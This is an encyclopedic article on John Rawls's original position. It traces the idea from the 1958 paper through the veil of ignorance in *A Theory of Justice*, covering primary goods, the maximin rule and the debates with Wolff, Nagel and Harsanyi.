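# Rawls's Original Position: Its Design and the Derivation of the Two Principles of Justice

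## The problem Rawls set himself and his first answer in 1958

The original position is a thought experiment in political philosophy about which principles people would agree on for their society under fair conditions. The American philosopher John Rawls (1921–2002) worked on the idea for more than forty years. In its best-known version, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the people choosing are behind a "veil of ignorance" and don't know who they are. Rawls argued that they would choose two principles, one securing the same basic liberties for everyone and the other limiting social and economic inequality. Rawls published an earlier version, without the veil, in a journal article in 1958, while he taught at Cornell University.

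Rawls uses "principle of justice" here to mean a standard for judging institutions. Institutions such as a tax code or a court system create positions and attach rights, duties, income and burdens to them, and we use a principle of justice to judge which ways of doing this are acceptable. He left aside the question of whether particular people or acts are just.

### Utilitarianism and the social contract

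The theory Rawls wanted to replace was utilitarianism. In its classical form, which he associated with Jeremy Bentham and Henry Sidgwick, the best institutions are the ones that produce the greatest total satisfaction. If u₁ is the welfare of the first member of society, u₂ that of the second, and so on up to the nth, the aim is to maximize

W = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ

Utilitarianism gives everyone's welfare the same weight in the sum of welfare. Utilitarians commonly also assume that people are alike in how they get satisfaction from things, and that each extra unit of income gives a person less satisfaction than the one before. These two assumptions favor equal incomes, because moving a dollar from a rich person to a poor one raises the total.

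Rawls (1958), in *Justice as Fairness*, granted that utilitarians could get this far toward equality but objected to their reasoning. They count only the total, so a large enough gain for some people can always make up for a loss to others. He compared the utilitarian lawmaker to an entrepreneur deciding how much of each commodity to produce. To this lawmaker, individuals are just different directions in which to send resources, and their relations to one another and the claims they could fairly press make no difference. Such objections were already old. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls (1921—2002)*, Rawls thought utilitarianism would survive every refutation until someone produced an equally systematic alternative.

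Rawls looked for an alternative to utilitarianism in the social contract tradition of Hobbes, Locke, Rousseau and Kant. A social contract argument justifies political arrangements by asking what free people would agree to. Because everyone must agree, a person who would lose nearly everything under an arrangement has reason to veto it, even if it would raise total welfare. Rawls's version does not require an actual contract, so it avoids the usual objection that none ever took place. His parties already live under institutions and agree only on standards for criticizing them, rather than founding a state or promising to obey a ruler. He thought people in any reflective society do this from time to time.

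### The two principles of 1958

Rawls applied his principles to what he called practices, meaning activities whose rules define offices, moves, penalties and so on, such as games, trials, markets and systems of property. Under the first principle, everyone who takes part in a practice, or is affected by it, has the same claim to "the most extensive liberty compatible with a like liberty for all". The second treats inequalities as arbitrary unless one can reasonably expect them to "work out for everyone's advantage" and the positions that carry them are "open to all".

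The second principle limits the first. Equal liberty is a presumption, and the second principle states what anyone who wants to depart from it must show. (The 1971 book gives liberty a much firmer priority.) By inequalities Rawls meant differences in benefits and burdens, such as wealth, prestige or liability to taxation. Citizens do not object to having both judges and senators, for example, though they may well object to what officials earn.

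An inequality is to "everyone's advantage" only if a representative person in every position has reason to prefer his prospects with it to his prospects without it. Some invented figures, in units of welfare, show how this test differs from adding up everyone's welfare.

| Practice | Position A | Position B | Position C | Total | Second principle of 1958 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 | the baseline |
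| Scheme 1 | 24 | 12 | 6 | 42 | forbids it |
| Scheme 2 | 18 | 12 | 11 | 41 | allows it |
| Scheme 3 | 14 | 13 | 12 | 39 | allows it |

A classical utilitarian would choose Scheme 1. Rawls's principle forbids it, since people in position C drop from 10 to 6 and no gain to A can compensate for that. The principle permits both Scheme 2 and Scheme 3 and does not rank them, because it requires every position to gain but does not require the worst-off position to gain as much as possible. Rawls later introduced that stronger requirement, which would select Scheme 3, as the difference principle.

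Higher pay for an office might benefit everybody by attracting talent, but the separate requirement of open positions means that candidates must still compete for the office on their merits. Rawls held that people whom the rules shut out could justly complain even if they benefited from the work of those who got in.

### The parties and their procedure

To show where such principles might come from, Rawls imagined a society with established practices. Its members are self-interested toward one another and keep to the practices because they expect to benefit. He allowed that these members might be groups, such as families or churches, which compete with each other even though the people within each group can be devoted to one another. He did not mean this as a theory of human nature. An account of justice has to begin with people who press claims on each other, because an association of saints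 with one common goal would have hardly any disputes about justice.

The parties are also rational. They know their interests fairly well, can work out the likely effects of a practice, and stick to their decisions when tempted. Rawls also assumed, unusually, that merely seeing someone better off does not, within limits, make them very unhappy. Their needs are similar or complementary, so they can benefit from cooperating, and they are close enough in power that normally none can dominate the rest.

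Rawls imagines members of a society who discuss from time to time whether anyone has a legitimate complaint against its existing practices. Before hearing any complaints, they must roughly agree on the principles for judging them. Each person proposes the principles by which he wants his own complaints judged, knowing that they will apply to everyone else's too. The principles they accept also bind them on later occasions. This is supposed to discourage self-serving proposals, since a principle that suits someone today may hurt him in a future dispute he cannot foresee. Each therefore has reason to propose something general. Rawls compared the result to the precautions a person would take in designing a practice "in which his enemy were to assign him his place".

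Rawls's 1958 argument has no veil of ignorance, as the philosopher Robert Paul Wolff (2015) has pointed out. The parties know their own talents, tastes and present position, and lack knowledge only of the future. Rawls did write at one point of a commitment made "without knowledge of what will be their peculiar condition", which comes close to the later idea, but this is the same ignorance that anyone has when signing a long-term agreement.

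Rawls reasons from this starting point to the two principles in a few steps. No party can get the others to accept special advantages for himself, so each may find it reasonable to begin from equality. If unequal rewards draw out better efforts and everyone ends up with more, then giving up the immediate gains of equality is a sensible investment, and only envy would lead a party to object. But no one will make a sacrifice for the others, so each insists on a share of the benefit.

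Wolff (2015), in *Rawls*, illustrates the step with a firm that makes washer-dryers and pays executives, assembly workers and loading-dock workers the same. Raising executives' pay attracts better managers, output rises, and some of the gain is left for everyone else after the managers' raise. Wolff calls this remainder the "inequality surplus". He also thinks the example exposes a weakness, because the raise is needed only if talented managers would otherwise choose the loading dock, and he finds it hard to believe that most of them would. This is an objection to many actual salaries, but a weaker one to the principle, which is conditional. If people would manage the firm just as well for ordinary pay, the extra pay does nothing for the dock workers and the principle does not permit it.

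Rawls appealed to a duty he called fair play to distinguish his account from a truce among equals, the view of justice that Glaucon presents in Plato's *Republic*. Such a truce lasts only as long as the balance of power. Under the duty of fair play, someone who has knowingly accepted the benefits of a practice he acknowledges to be fair owes it to the others to do his part when his turn comes, even if he could get away with not doing it. A tax-dodger who enjoys what government provides violates this duty. Rawls also argued that accepting the duty is part of recognizing other people as persons, though he described this argument as "unhappily obscure".

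### The musicians and the slaveholder

Rawls compared his approach with a rival one that also drew on game theory. In *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher* (1955), the British philosopher Richard Braithwaite had tried to settle a quarrel between two neighbors, a jazz trumpeter and a classical pianist, who disturbed each other by playing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* credits him as the first professional philosopher to apply game theory formally to an ethical problem.

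Matthew, the trumpeter, would rather they both play at once than neither play. Luke, the pianist, would rather have silence. If they fail to agree and both play, Luke therefore suffers more, which gives Matthew what game theorists call a threat advantage. In Braithwaite's solution, Matthew gets 26 evenings and Luke gets 17.

Rawls changed the instruments to show what was wrong with the analysis. If Matthew plays the drums and does not care at all whether Luke, now a violinist, plays or not, the same analysis makes it fair for Matthew to play whenever he likes. Rawls wrote, "To each according to his threat advantage is hardly the principle of fairness". He did not dispute the mathematics, or game theory as an account of how amoral egoists behave. He thought the mistake was to take the two men's preferences and relative positions as given and then work out a division from there. His own procedure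 requires them first to agree on a general principle for judging such disputes, including future ones in which the other man might hold the threat.

That is an improvement, but it depends on Matthew believing that his luck could change. If he expects to keep playing the trumpet and not minding the noise, he has little to fear from a rule that favors people like him.

The second case is slavery, where Rawls argued directly against the utilitarians. He granted that they could condemn slavery on the ground that the slaveholder gains less than the slave loses and that an inefficient labor system harms society. He objected to the form of that argument. It counts the slaveholder's profits in favor of slavery unless something outweighs them, so with different figures it could justify slavery. Rawls held that the profits are no reason at all for the practice, because the slaveholder has no title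 to them. The office of slaveholder rests on no principle that both parties could acknowledge, since neither would accept it without knowing whether he would be slaveholder or slave.

Rawls considered how a utilitarian might reply. The utilitarian could say that the common-sense belief that slavery is always unjust is useful, since slavery nearly always makes people worse off, but that in the rare case where slavery produced the greatest satisfaction, it would be right and the belief would be mistaken. Rawls answered that special circumstances may excuse slavery for a time, as when a society inherits it and has to dismantle it piece by piece, but the slaveholder's advantage never excuses it. A utilitarian could also count unjust gains as zero, but Rawls said that the principles of justice would then determine which gains count, and the result would be a different theory.

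The argument is persuasive to anyone who already thinks that a claim counts only if others could acknowledge the principle behind it, but it does not show that a utilitarian who denies this is being inconsistent. Rawls's first principle also allows an exception whenever an inequality benefits every position, and nothing else in the paper rules out a loss of liberty that leaves even those who lose it better off. The claim that "slavery is always unjust" therefore holds only if slaves never gain in that way.

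### What the paper left unproved

Rawls wrote that his remarks "are not offered as a proof" that the parties would settle on the two principles. He wanted to show that self-interested and rational people *could* acknowledge them.

Rawls was bolder in the version of the paper that came out in a 1962 collection. In the passage that Wolff (2010) quotes in *Part IV Applications*, he still disclaims a rigorous proof, but he calls the central claim "intended as a theorem" and holds that the parties *will* settle on these two principles. Such a theorem is attractive because, on Wolff's reading as the philosopher Charles Taylor explains it in *On Social Justice*, anyone who was rationally self-interested and accepted that there must be some morality would have to accept this one. Taylor doubts that any derivation could do so much, since even the best strategy for a self-interested person lacks the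 authority of a moral obligation. The 1958 paper escapes some of this criticism because Rawls openly built moral constraints into the procedure from the start and never tried to derive morality from self-interest alone.

Wolff attacked the theorem in a 1966 *Journal of Philosophy* article, "A Refutation of Rawls' Theorem on Justice" (title from the notes to Barry (1978), *Robert Paul Wolff Understanding Rawls*). Wolff (2010), in *Applications Rawls Second Installment*, reexamined the case and found two faults in the derivation.

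One problem is that the discussion has no rule for ending. A player who proposes "everything for myself" loses nothing by repeating it forever. A time limit would only help the last speaker, who could demand, for example, that people with naturally curly hair get first pick of the good jobs, provided the others still did better than with no agreement. Rawls had a partial defense, because in his procedure nobody's complaint is heard until everyone agrees. But this means that delay hurts the people with complaints, while those whom the existing practices favor can wait.

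The other, more serious fault is that the parties know how talented they are, and the second principle awards the best positions by open competition. Suppose one job in ten is a good one. Under competition, good jobs pay 30 and ordinary jobs 12. Under a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard, the work is done a little less well, and the figures fall to 28 and 11. If equal pay would give everyone 10, both schemes make everyone better off than equality. A person of modest talent gets 12 under competition but would average 12.7 under the lottery, with a one-in-ten chance of 28 and otherwise 11. A highly talented person can count on 30 under competition and wants to keep it. Self-interest therefore leads the two to favor different schemes, and the parties cannot agree unanimously.

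Wolff's second objection depends only on the parties knowing their own abilities, so Rawls would not weaken it much by repeating his 1958 claim that they are not really bargaining. The binding commitment was meant to make them impartial because their future was uncertain, but people can predict their future talents fairly well.

Wolff raised a further difficulty about the phrase "everyone's advantage". A scheme is to everyone's advantage if everyone does better under it than under equality, but many schemes may meet that standard while favoring different positions, like Schemes 2 and 3 in the table. The parties would then have no agreed way to choose among them.

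According to Wolff, Rawls looked dismayed when he heard of the refutation at a philosophers' meeting, but brightened when Wolff added that a later essay, "Distributive Justice" (1967), had changed the theory in a way that met all the objections. That essay introduced the veil of ignorance. Wolff (2011) observes in *Gospel According to Saint John* that once the parties know nothing that sets them apart, they cannot disagree, and the bargaining game becomes a problem of rational choice.

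## How the choice is set up in the 1971 book

### From the 1958 paper to the book

According to Gary Banham's *Rawls' Original "Original Position"* (2011), Rawls first used the term "original position" in a 1963 paper, "Constitutional Liberty and the Concept of Justice". He kept the procedure from 1958 but also considered the objection that some people might prefer a caste system. He answered it both for parties who know their talents and for parties who do not. Those who do not know their talents have to remember how unlikely they are to end up in the highest caste.

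Rawls then added the "veil of ignorance" in "Distributive Justice" (1967), as Banham (2011) notes in *Rawls and Distributive Justice (I)*. In the same essay he named the difference principle and required society to justify its inequalities to the least advantaged group, which settled the meaning of "everyone's advantage". But he made little use of the veil there and did not try to show that the parties would choose his principles. In the lecture *Distributive Justice: Some Addenda* (1968), he said he had "nowhere given an adequate discussion" of this derivation.

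The preface to Rawls (1971), *A Theory of Justice*, suggests that Rawls did not adopt the veil to escape Wolff's 1966 refutation. He had sent the 1967 essay to the publisher before Wolff's article came out, and the philosopher Allan Gibbard's objections to the veil show that it was already in Rawls's manuscript of 1964–65. People who do not know what they want cannot tell which principles would serve them, so to meet Gibbard's objections Rawls added a theory of what is good for people, which led to the idea of primary goods. Another critic, David Diamond, complained that Rawls's treatment of equality ignored status, and Rawls eventually responded by counting self-respect as a primary good.

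Rawls compares his method to price theory, in which an economist describes traders with certain wants and works out where their exchanges will settle. The result may be stable without being just, since two groups that hate each other can also reach a stable balance. Rawls therefore builds moral conditions into the starting point, so that whatever the parties agree to will be fair. He hopes for "a kind of moral geometry", in which the principles follow strictly from the description of the choice, but admits that his own reasoning falls far short of it. He suspects that for every traditional view of justice there is some starting point from which people would choose it. If so, deriving the two principles proves little until he has defended each feature of the starting point he prefers.

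### When questions of justice arise

People need principles of justice only under certain conditions, which Rawls calls the circumstances of justice and takes largely from David Hume. Many people live in the same territory at the same time. They are similar enough in strength and intelligence that nobody can dominate the rest. Resources are moderately scarce, so cooperation is worthwhile but does not produce enough to satisfy everyone. People have different plans of life and different religious and political beliefs, and they make conflicting claims on what they produce together. Without these conditions, Rawls wrote, there would be no occasion for justice, just as there would be none for physical courage if nothing threatened life and limb.

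The parties know that their society meets these conditions. Rough equality of power matters less here than it did in 1958, when it kept the parties from dictating terms to one another. A party who does not know his strength cannot exploit it, so the condition now describes only the kind of society the principles are for. Hume concluded from this condition that we would owe kindness but not justice to creatures too weak to resist us. Rawls is not committed to this. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains, he bases equality on two "moral powers", the capacity to form and pursue a conception of a good life and the capacity for a sense of justice, and a weak person can have both.

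### The list of conceptions and the formal constraints

The parties do not have to invent principles. Rawls hands them a short list and asks them to agree unanimously on the best item, comparing two at a time. The list contains:

- the two principles of justice, in lexical order;
- mixed conceptions, which keep equal liberty but bring in average utility, with or without a guaranteed minimum or a limit on inequality;
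- classical utility, average utility and perfectionism, which directs society to promote human excellence;
- intuitionist views, which balance several principles against each other without a fixed ranking;
- three forms of egoism, which Rawls includes in order to show why they do not qualify.

Rawls had the parties choose from a list of conceptions of justice because he could not guarantee that they would think of the best one by themselves. There might not be a best one, if every conception has another that improves on it. As Rawls acknowledged, the argument therefore shows at most that the two principles are better than the other conceptions on the list.

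Rawls also excluded conceptions that change with circumstances, such as one principle for poor societies and another for rich ones. He argued that some deeper principle must explain which principle applies in which circumstances, and that this deeper principle is the real candidate. His own view comes close to breaking this rule, because liberty has priority only where social conditions allow people to exercise their liberties effectively. He could reply that both cases fall under one general conception, which requires society to distribute all primary goods equally unless an unequal distribution benefits everyone.

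Every conception on the list must also meet five formal constraints:

- **Generality.** A principle may not contain proper names, or descriptions rigged to pick out a particular person.
- **Universality.** It must apply to everyone, everyone must be able to understand it, and it must not defeat itself when everyone acts on it.
- **Publicity.** The parties choose on the assumption that everyone will know the principles and know that others accept them.
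- **Ordering.** The principles must rank conflicting claims, as completely as possible and without circles, and the ranking may not depend on anyone's power to threaten.
- **Finality.** There is no higher standard to appeal to. The principles override law, custom and self-interest.

Generality and universality are easy to confuse. "Everyone is to serve Pericles" is universal because it applies to everyone, but it is not general because it names a person. A rule that applies only to people with a certain hair color is general but not universal.

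The constraints leave all the traditional conceptions on the list and remove the egoistic ones.

| Form of egoism | What it prescribes | Constraint it violates |
|---|---|---|
| First-person dictatorship | Everyone serves my interests | Generality, because "my" picks out one person |
| Free-riding | Everyone acts justly except me, when I choose not to | Generality, for the same reason |
| General egoism | Everyone pursues his own interests as he pleases | Ordering, because nothing ranks the competing claims and force or cunning decides |

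General egoism keeps one role in the theory. It is the situation the parties would be left with if they failed to agree.

Rawls thought the constraints were reasonable given the purpose of principles of justice, which is to settle disputes among people who have to live together. He did not claim that they follow from the meaning of the word "moral". Publicity is the most contested constraint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that utilitarians such as Sidgwick have denied that it bears on whether a principle is correct. On their view, the right principle might be one that produces better results when few people know about it, so they have no reason to accept Rawls's starting point as it stands.

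### What the veil hides

A party behind the veil does not know his class, social status, intelligence, strength, values or plan of life, or whether he is cautious or optimistic. He also does not know how rich or developed his society is, or which generation he belongs to. He does know general facts, including facts about economics, psychology and how societies work, because a principle that people could not learn to live by would be a bad choice. Rawls adds that the parties should prefer principles that rest on simple general facts, since ordinary citizens will have to understand the grounds for them.

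Anyone can take up the original position at any time by arguing only from the permitted information. Rawls warned against picturing it as an assembly of everyone who will ever live.

Some critics find it irrational to choose principles while knowing so little. Part of Rawls's answer is that full information would produce no definite result. People who knew their situations would bargain, and the outcome would depend on who could hold out longest. Behind the veil, a party or coalition could threaten to hold out but would not know which principles to hold out for. Wolff's objection about talented and less talented parties does not apply for the same reason.

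The parties also reason alike, so Rawls can study the choice of one party picked at random and conclude that all would choose the same. This makes unanimity possible, whereas fully informed people could agree unanimously on only a few obvious cases. But it also makes the "agreement" seem to add little, since one person would reach the same conclusion alone. The remaining contractual element is that each party commits himself permanently to the principles and relies on the others to keep to them.

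Rawls's other reason is moral. He thought the accidents of birth should not influence which principles a society adopts, and ignorance of those accidents keeps them out. He was open about designing the situation "so that we get the desired solution". This weakens his argument less than it might seem to, provided each restriction is reasonable in its own right. Few people would defend a principle by saying it suits their own class or race. Hiding a person's religion or ideals is harder to justify, because believers regard their faith as a reason for action and would not equate it with being born rich.

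The usual alternative is a thin veil, which hides only the chooser's own identity. He knows everyone's desires and circumstances but not which are his, so he gives every desire equal weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy associates the thin veil with utilitarians, including the economist John Harsanyi.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a town of 100 people is deciding whether to segregate its swimming pool. Ninety residents have grown up prejudiced and would each gain 1 unit of satisfaction from segregation. The ten whom it would shut out would each lose 6. Behind a thin veil, the chooser has a 90 percent chance of being in the majority, and his expected gain is

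0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 6 = 0.3

so he prefers segregation. Rawls's parties cannot make this calculation. They have no information about anyone's prejudices, and they are choosing the principles by which to judge the institutions that taught people those prejudices.

A utilitarian could reply that the chooser should look further ahead and consider how an integrated pool would change the residents' tastes. Rawls had already argued in 1968 that social systems shape what people want, so a choice between systems requires some standard for judging wants. The utilitarian's standard is total satisfaction over time, and a utilitarian might well oppose segregation on that basis. Rawls and the utilitarian would still disagree, as they do about the slaveholder's profits, over whether the pleasure of excluding others should count in favor of a practice at all.

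The thick veil also prevents the parties from knowing how many people occupy each social position, so they cannot work out their chances of being in any of them. This restriction is less clearly a matter of fairness, and it strongly affects whether they would choose average utility.

### What the parties want

The parties do not know their own aims, but they can still want what Rawls calls primary goods, things that would help with almost any aim. In the 1968 lecture he listed liberty, opportunity, income, wealth, health and "educated intelligence", with self-respect perhaps the most important. In the book he measures people's prospects only by *social* primary goods, which institutions define or distribute. These are rights and liberties, powers and opportunities, income and wealth, and later self-respect. He assumes each party prefers more of these to less. Someone who turns out not to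 want a larger share can decline it.

Rawls also uses primary goods to measure who is better off. A monk and a racing driver with the same rights, opportunities and income count as equally well off, even if the monk is content and the driver is frustrated because racing is expensive. Rawls considered the objection that society should instead measure the satisfaction people get from these goods. He replied that people can adjust their aims to what they can reasonably expect, and that citizens need a measure they can all check, since they could hardly agree on how successful each person's life is.

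The measure requires less information than utilitarianism does. To add up welfare, a utilitarian has to know how large each gain and loss is on a common scale. To apply the difference principle, one only has to identify the least advantaged group and tell whether a change makes its members better or worse off. One still has to weigh different goods against each other, as when a worker has more say at the workplace but lower pay. Rawls reduces this problem by keeping basic liberties equal and outside the comparison, and by requiring weights only for the least advantaged. To set those weights, he asks which combination of goods it would be rational for someone in that group to prefer, and he concedes that this still takes some intuition.

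Each party tries to get as many primary goods as possible and takes no interest in how the others do. Rawls compares them to players who want the highest score they can get and do not care whether they win. This does not make them egoists, because a party's unknown aims may include his children's happiness or the spread of his religion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Rawls later described the parties as trustees, and a trustee who gave away a client's money to help another trustee's client would fail in his duty, however generous his motive.

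The parties are also free of envy, much as they were in 1958. Real people do feel envy, so Rawls now splits the argument in two. He first derives principles without envy because, he argues, envy tends to make everyone worse off. He then asks whether a society based on those principles would produce enough envy to undermine it. If it would, the parties would have to reconsider.

### Benevolence and saving for the future

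Rawls assumes that the parties do not care about one another, and he relies on the veil of ignorance to make up for this. A party who might turn out to belong to any religion has to consider how a law on worship would affect members of every religion, much as a benevolent person would. Rawls could have made the parties benevolent and well informed instead, but then he would have had to say how benevolent they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks, for example, whether they should care about others half as much as about themselves, or a fifth as much. Rawls could also have made them benevolent behind the veil, but he thought this an unnecessarily strong assumption and wanted the theory to rest on weak ones.

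The veil of ignorance protects only people whose place a party might turn out to occupy, so it does not protect later generations when the parties choose a principle for saving. The parties know that they all belong to the same generation, though not which one. Earlier generations have either saved or not, and nothing the parties decide can change that. Whichever generation theirs is, they therefore lose nothing and avoid a sacrifice by agreeing that nobody has to save for later generations. A party can propose this principle without the risk of being its victim, a risk he would run if he proposed a selfish principle on other matters.

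Rawls's solution in 1971 was to assume that each party cares about some people in the next generation, as the head of a family cares about his children, and that everyone in the next generation has someone who cares about him. This gives the parties a reason to save, but it introduces the kind of affection that Rawls had otherwise tried to do without. It also gives weak protection against damage that takes a century to appear, because the parties' concern reaches only a generation or two ahead. Jane English and others criticized the assumption about heads of families, and feminist critics connected it with the neglect of justice within the family, since a person who speaks for a whole household may overlook how it treats its members.

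In the 1999 revised edition, Rawls had a better solution, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. The parties must assume that all earlier generations followed the same principle that they now choose. A party who proposes saving nothing must then suppose that his ancestors saved nothing for him. Behind the veil, self-interest now gives him a reason to propose some saving, so Rawls no longer needs to give the parties special feelings toward their descendants to explain why they would save.

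### Do primary goods favor individualists?

The philosopher Thomas Nagel objected in a 1973 review, "Rawls on Justice", that primary goods are more useful for some ways of life than for others. Income and personal liberty greatly help someone who wants to start a business or travel, but they are less help to someone who believes that people can live well only in a society united by one faith, or only where property is held in common. Rawls remarks that people can decline a larger share, but this option does not help such a person, because he needs other people to live differently. Nagel thought that mutual disinterest and the absence of envy strengthened this individualistic bias.

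The objection threatens the fairness of the whole procedure. The political philosopher János Kis, in *Behind the Veil of Ignorance*, observes that Rawls's set-up implies that primary goods are neutral. If they are not, people with communal ideals cannot point this out from behind the veil, because nobody there knows that he has such ideals.

Rawls replied in "Fairness to Goodness" (1975), denying that a concern for primary goods is a concern for private riches. People who want a communal life can use their liberty of association to pool their resources, as many religious communities do. He also denied that a fair procedure has to be equally favorable to every way of life. Some ideals will lose followers in a society of equal liberty, and he did not think this unfair to them as long as the background conditions are just. The parties represent free and equal persons, who have an interest in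 being able to form and revise their aims as well as in achieving their current ones.

This reply works well for a monastery, whose members choose to join, but less well for someone who thinks the whole society must share a faith or abolish private wealth, because voluntary association cannot bring that about. Rawls responds that no one may claim the power to organize everyone else's life around a single ideal. That is a substantive moral position, and Nagel argued that the choice of primary goods already presupposes one.

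Rawls later stated the presupposition openly. In his foreword to the reissued first edition, T. M. Scanlon lists the nature and justification of primary goods among the important matters Rawls revised. In 1971 they were things that any rational person would want, whatever else he wanted. In the later account they are what people need as free and equal citizens to develop and use the two moral powers and pursue their aims. On this account, a monk with no interest in money still needs legal rights, and enough resources to leave the monastery if he loses his faith. The new definition depends on an ideal of citizenship instead of a doubtful generalization about what everybody wants. Someone who sees the ability to reconsider his faith as a temptation rather than a power worth protecting has little reason to accept that ideal.

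## Why the parties choose the two principles over utility

Rawls reworded the two principles several times in the 1971 book. In the final version, the first, the equal liberty principle, gives each person an equal right to "the most extensive total system of equal basic liberties" that everyone else can have too. The basic liberties are, roughly, the rights to vote and hold office, freedom of speech and assembly, liberty of conscience, freedom of thought, freedom of the person, the right to own personal property, and freedom from arbitrary arrest. Under the second principle, social and economic inequalities must be "to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged", after society has set aside fair savings for later generations. They must also be attached to positions "open to all under conditions of fair equality of opportunity".

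These requirements are lexically ordered, with equal liberty first, then fair equality of opportunity, then the difference principle. All three come before efficiency or the total of advantages. A government may therefore limit a liberty only for the sake of liberty. It may not trade some citizens' political rights for higher incomes, even if those citizens would gain from the exchange.

Three invented societies show how the difference principle works when the equal liberties and fair equality of opportunity are already in place. Each society has three groups of the same size, and the figures are units of primary goods per person.

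| Society | Worst-off group | Middle group | Best-off group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 12 | 15 | 25 | 17.3 |
| C | 11 | 30 | 60 | 33.7 |

The difference principle selects B, but C has the highest average share. Utilitarians average satisfaction rather than primary goods, and satisfaction may rise more slowly than income. Even if it grows only with the square root of a person's share, C still has the highest average satisfaction, at 5.5 against 4.1 in B.

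If these are the only possible societies, C is unjust by Rawls's standard, because the poorest would gain if the two richer groups had less. He is more lenient toward a society whose inequalities help the poorest but would help them more if they were somewhat larger. If shares of 11, 13 and 18 were also possible, a society with those shares would be "just throughout" but not perfectly just.

### From equality to the worst-off position

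Rawls begins much as he did in 1958. A party picked at random first proposes equal shares of everything, then accepts inequalities that leave everyone with more.

This takes the parties from A to B, but it could just as well take them from A to C, where every group also has more than 10. Rawls chooses between B and C by judging inequalities from the position of the least advantaged. The only reason he gives at this stage is that doing so makes the principle definite. A self-interested party who might end up in any of the three groups needs a better reason, and Rawls looks for one in the theory of choice under uncertainty.

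### The maximin rule and its conditions

Under the maximin rule, a person chooses the option whose worst outcome is better than the worst outcome of any other option. Rawls illustrates the rule with a table of gains and losses in hundreds of dollars. The person chooses a row without knowing which of three circumstances holds. The last column, added here, shows the average gain if all three are equally likely.

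| Decision | Circumstance 1 | Circumstance 2 | Circumstance 3 | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −7 | 8 | 12 | 4.3 |
| Second | −8 | 7 | 14 | 4.3 |
| Third | 5 | 6 | 8 | 6.3 |

Maximin selects the third decision, which guarantees at least $500. That decision also has the highest average payoff if the three circumstances are equally likely, so the table does not show why anyone should prefer maximin to maximizing the average. The two methods can lead to different choices only when the probabilities are unequal. If circumstance 1 has a 10 percent chance and the others 45 percent each, the second decision is worth $865 on average and the third $680.

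Rawls's other table separates the two rules more sharply. One option pays 0 or n, and the other pays 1/n or 1. With n = 100 and amounts in dollars, the choice is this:

| Option | Circumstance 1 | Circumstance 2 | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | $0 | $100 | $50 |
| Safe option | $0.01 | $1 | $0.505 |

Maximin favors the safe option because it guarantees a cent. On average gains, that is the better choice only if circumstance 1 is more than about 99.99 percent likely. Rawls agrees that at some point in the series, as n grows, following maximin becomes irrational. He treats it as a rule of thumb that suits a situation with three features:

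- The person has strong reason to distrust estimates of probability.
- He cares little for anything above the minimum that maximin secures.
- The other options have outcomes he could hardly accept.

The veil of ignorance makes the parties distrust probabilities, because they can barely list the possible outcomes, let alone say how likely each one is. Rawls designed the original position to have this feature, so relying on it is only as justified as his reasons for the design.

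Whether the minimum is satisfactory depends on what life is like for the least advantaged under the two principles. In his 2001 restatement of the theory, Rawls says that by the minimum he meant their situation in a society with reasonably favorable conditions, though he had not said so expressly in 1971. Some readers had supposed he meant a natural level below which a person's welfare collapses. Someone who is sure of equal liberties and a decent income has little reason to risk the liberties, but it is less obvious that he would have no interest in more income.

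The last condition holds if utility could require something intolerable. In the 1971 book Rawls mentions slavery and serfdom, but he later preferred a less drastic case, where a large majority gains from limiting the political rights and religious freedom of a small, weak minority. Utilitarians reply that in the real world such restrictions almost never maximize welfare. Rawls thought the parties would still rather write their liberties into the principles than make them depend on "speculative actuarial calculations".

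These conditions make a good case for the two principles against average utility, but only because of the liberties. They give little reason to prefer B to C. Everyone in C has the same liberties, and if 12 units is a satisfactory minimum, 11 is hardly intolerable. Rawls later accepted this. In 2001 he held that the maximin guidelines are "quite decisive" for equal liberties but "lend little support to the difference principle", and he called his failure to explain this "a serious fault" of the earlier book.

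### Harsanyi and equal probabilities

Harsanyi had used a similar thought experiment, with a thin veil, in papers of 1953 and 1955, before Rawls published his, and drew the opposite conclusion. As Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, restates it, a person makes a moral judgment between social systems when he chooses as if he had the same chance of taking anyone's place, with that person's tastes as well as circumstances. In a society of n people, his expected utility is

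(1/n)u₁ + (1/n)u₂ + … + (1/n)uₙ = (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)/n

which is the average utility of its members. A rational person who maximizes expected utility will therefore choose average utility as his principle.

Harsanyi thinks maximin leads to absurd choices. In his example, a New Yorker has two job offers, a dull one at home and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight the next day. Under maximin, he should stay, because the plane might crash. Suppose, with invented figures, that the dull job is worth 50 to him, the excellent one 100, and death minus one million. If the risk of a crash is one in a million, the Chicago offer still has an expected value of about 99.

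Rawls could accept all of this. He had already denied in 1971 that maximin is a good rule in general, and he repeats in his reply to Harsanyi that such a view would be "simply irrational". Harsanyi aims another example at the difference principle. A doctor has enough antibiotic for one of two pneumonia patients, one otherwise healthy and the other dying of cancer. Harsanyi says the principle would require giving the drug to the cancer patient, who is worse off, though it would do the other patient far more good. But Rawls's principle applies to how the basic structure distributes social primary goods, not to doctors' decisions about whom to treat.

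Harsanyi's argument about probability is harder to answer. Someone who prefers a bet that pays $100 if a candidate wins an election to one that pays $100 if the candidate loses acts as if the candidate has at least an even chance, whether or not the bettor has thought about the odds. Harsanyi says that a party who follows maximin similarly acts as if he were nearly certain to be the worst-off person in society, and that nothing justifies this belief. Equal chances at least express the idea that everyone's interests deserve the same weight. But the bet shows only that choices imply some probabilities. To conclude that these should be equal, Harsanyi also needs the idea of equal weight or a rule for assigning probabilities in ignorance.

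In 1971 Rawls attacked the principle of insufficient reason, under which a person with no evidence treats all possibilities as equally likely. For example, someone faced with one of two urns holding different mixtures of black and red balls, and no clue which it is, gives each a probability of one half. Rawls doubts that anyone should stake his whole life prospects on such a number, particularly when his descendants will have to live with the result and could call the gamble irresponsible. Harsanyi replies that everyone except the worst-off person could likewise complain of an ancestor who had sacrificed their interests to that person's.

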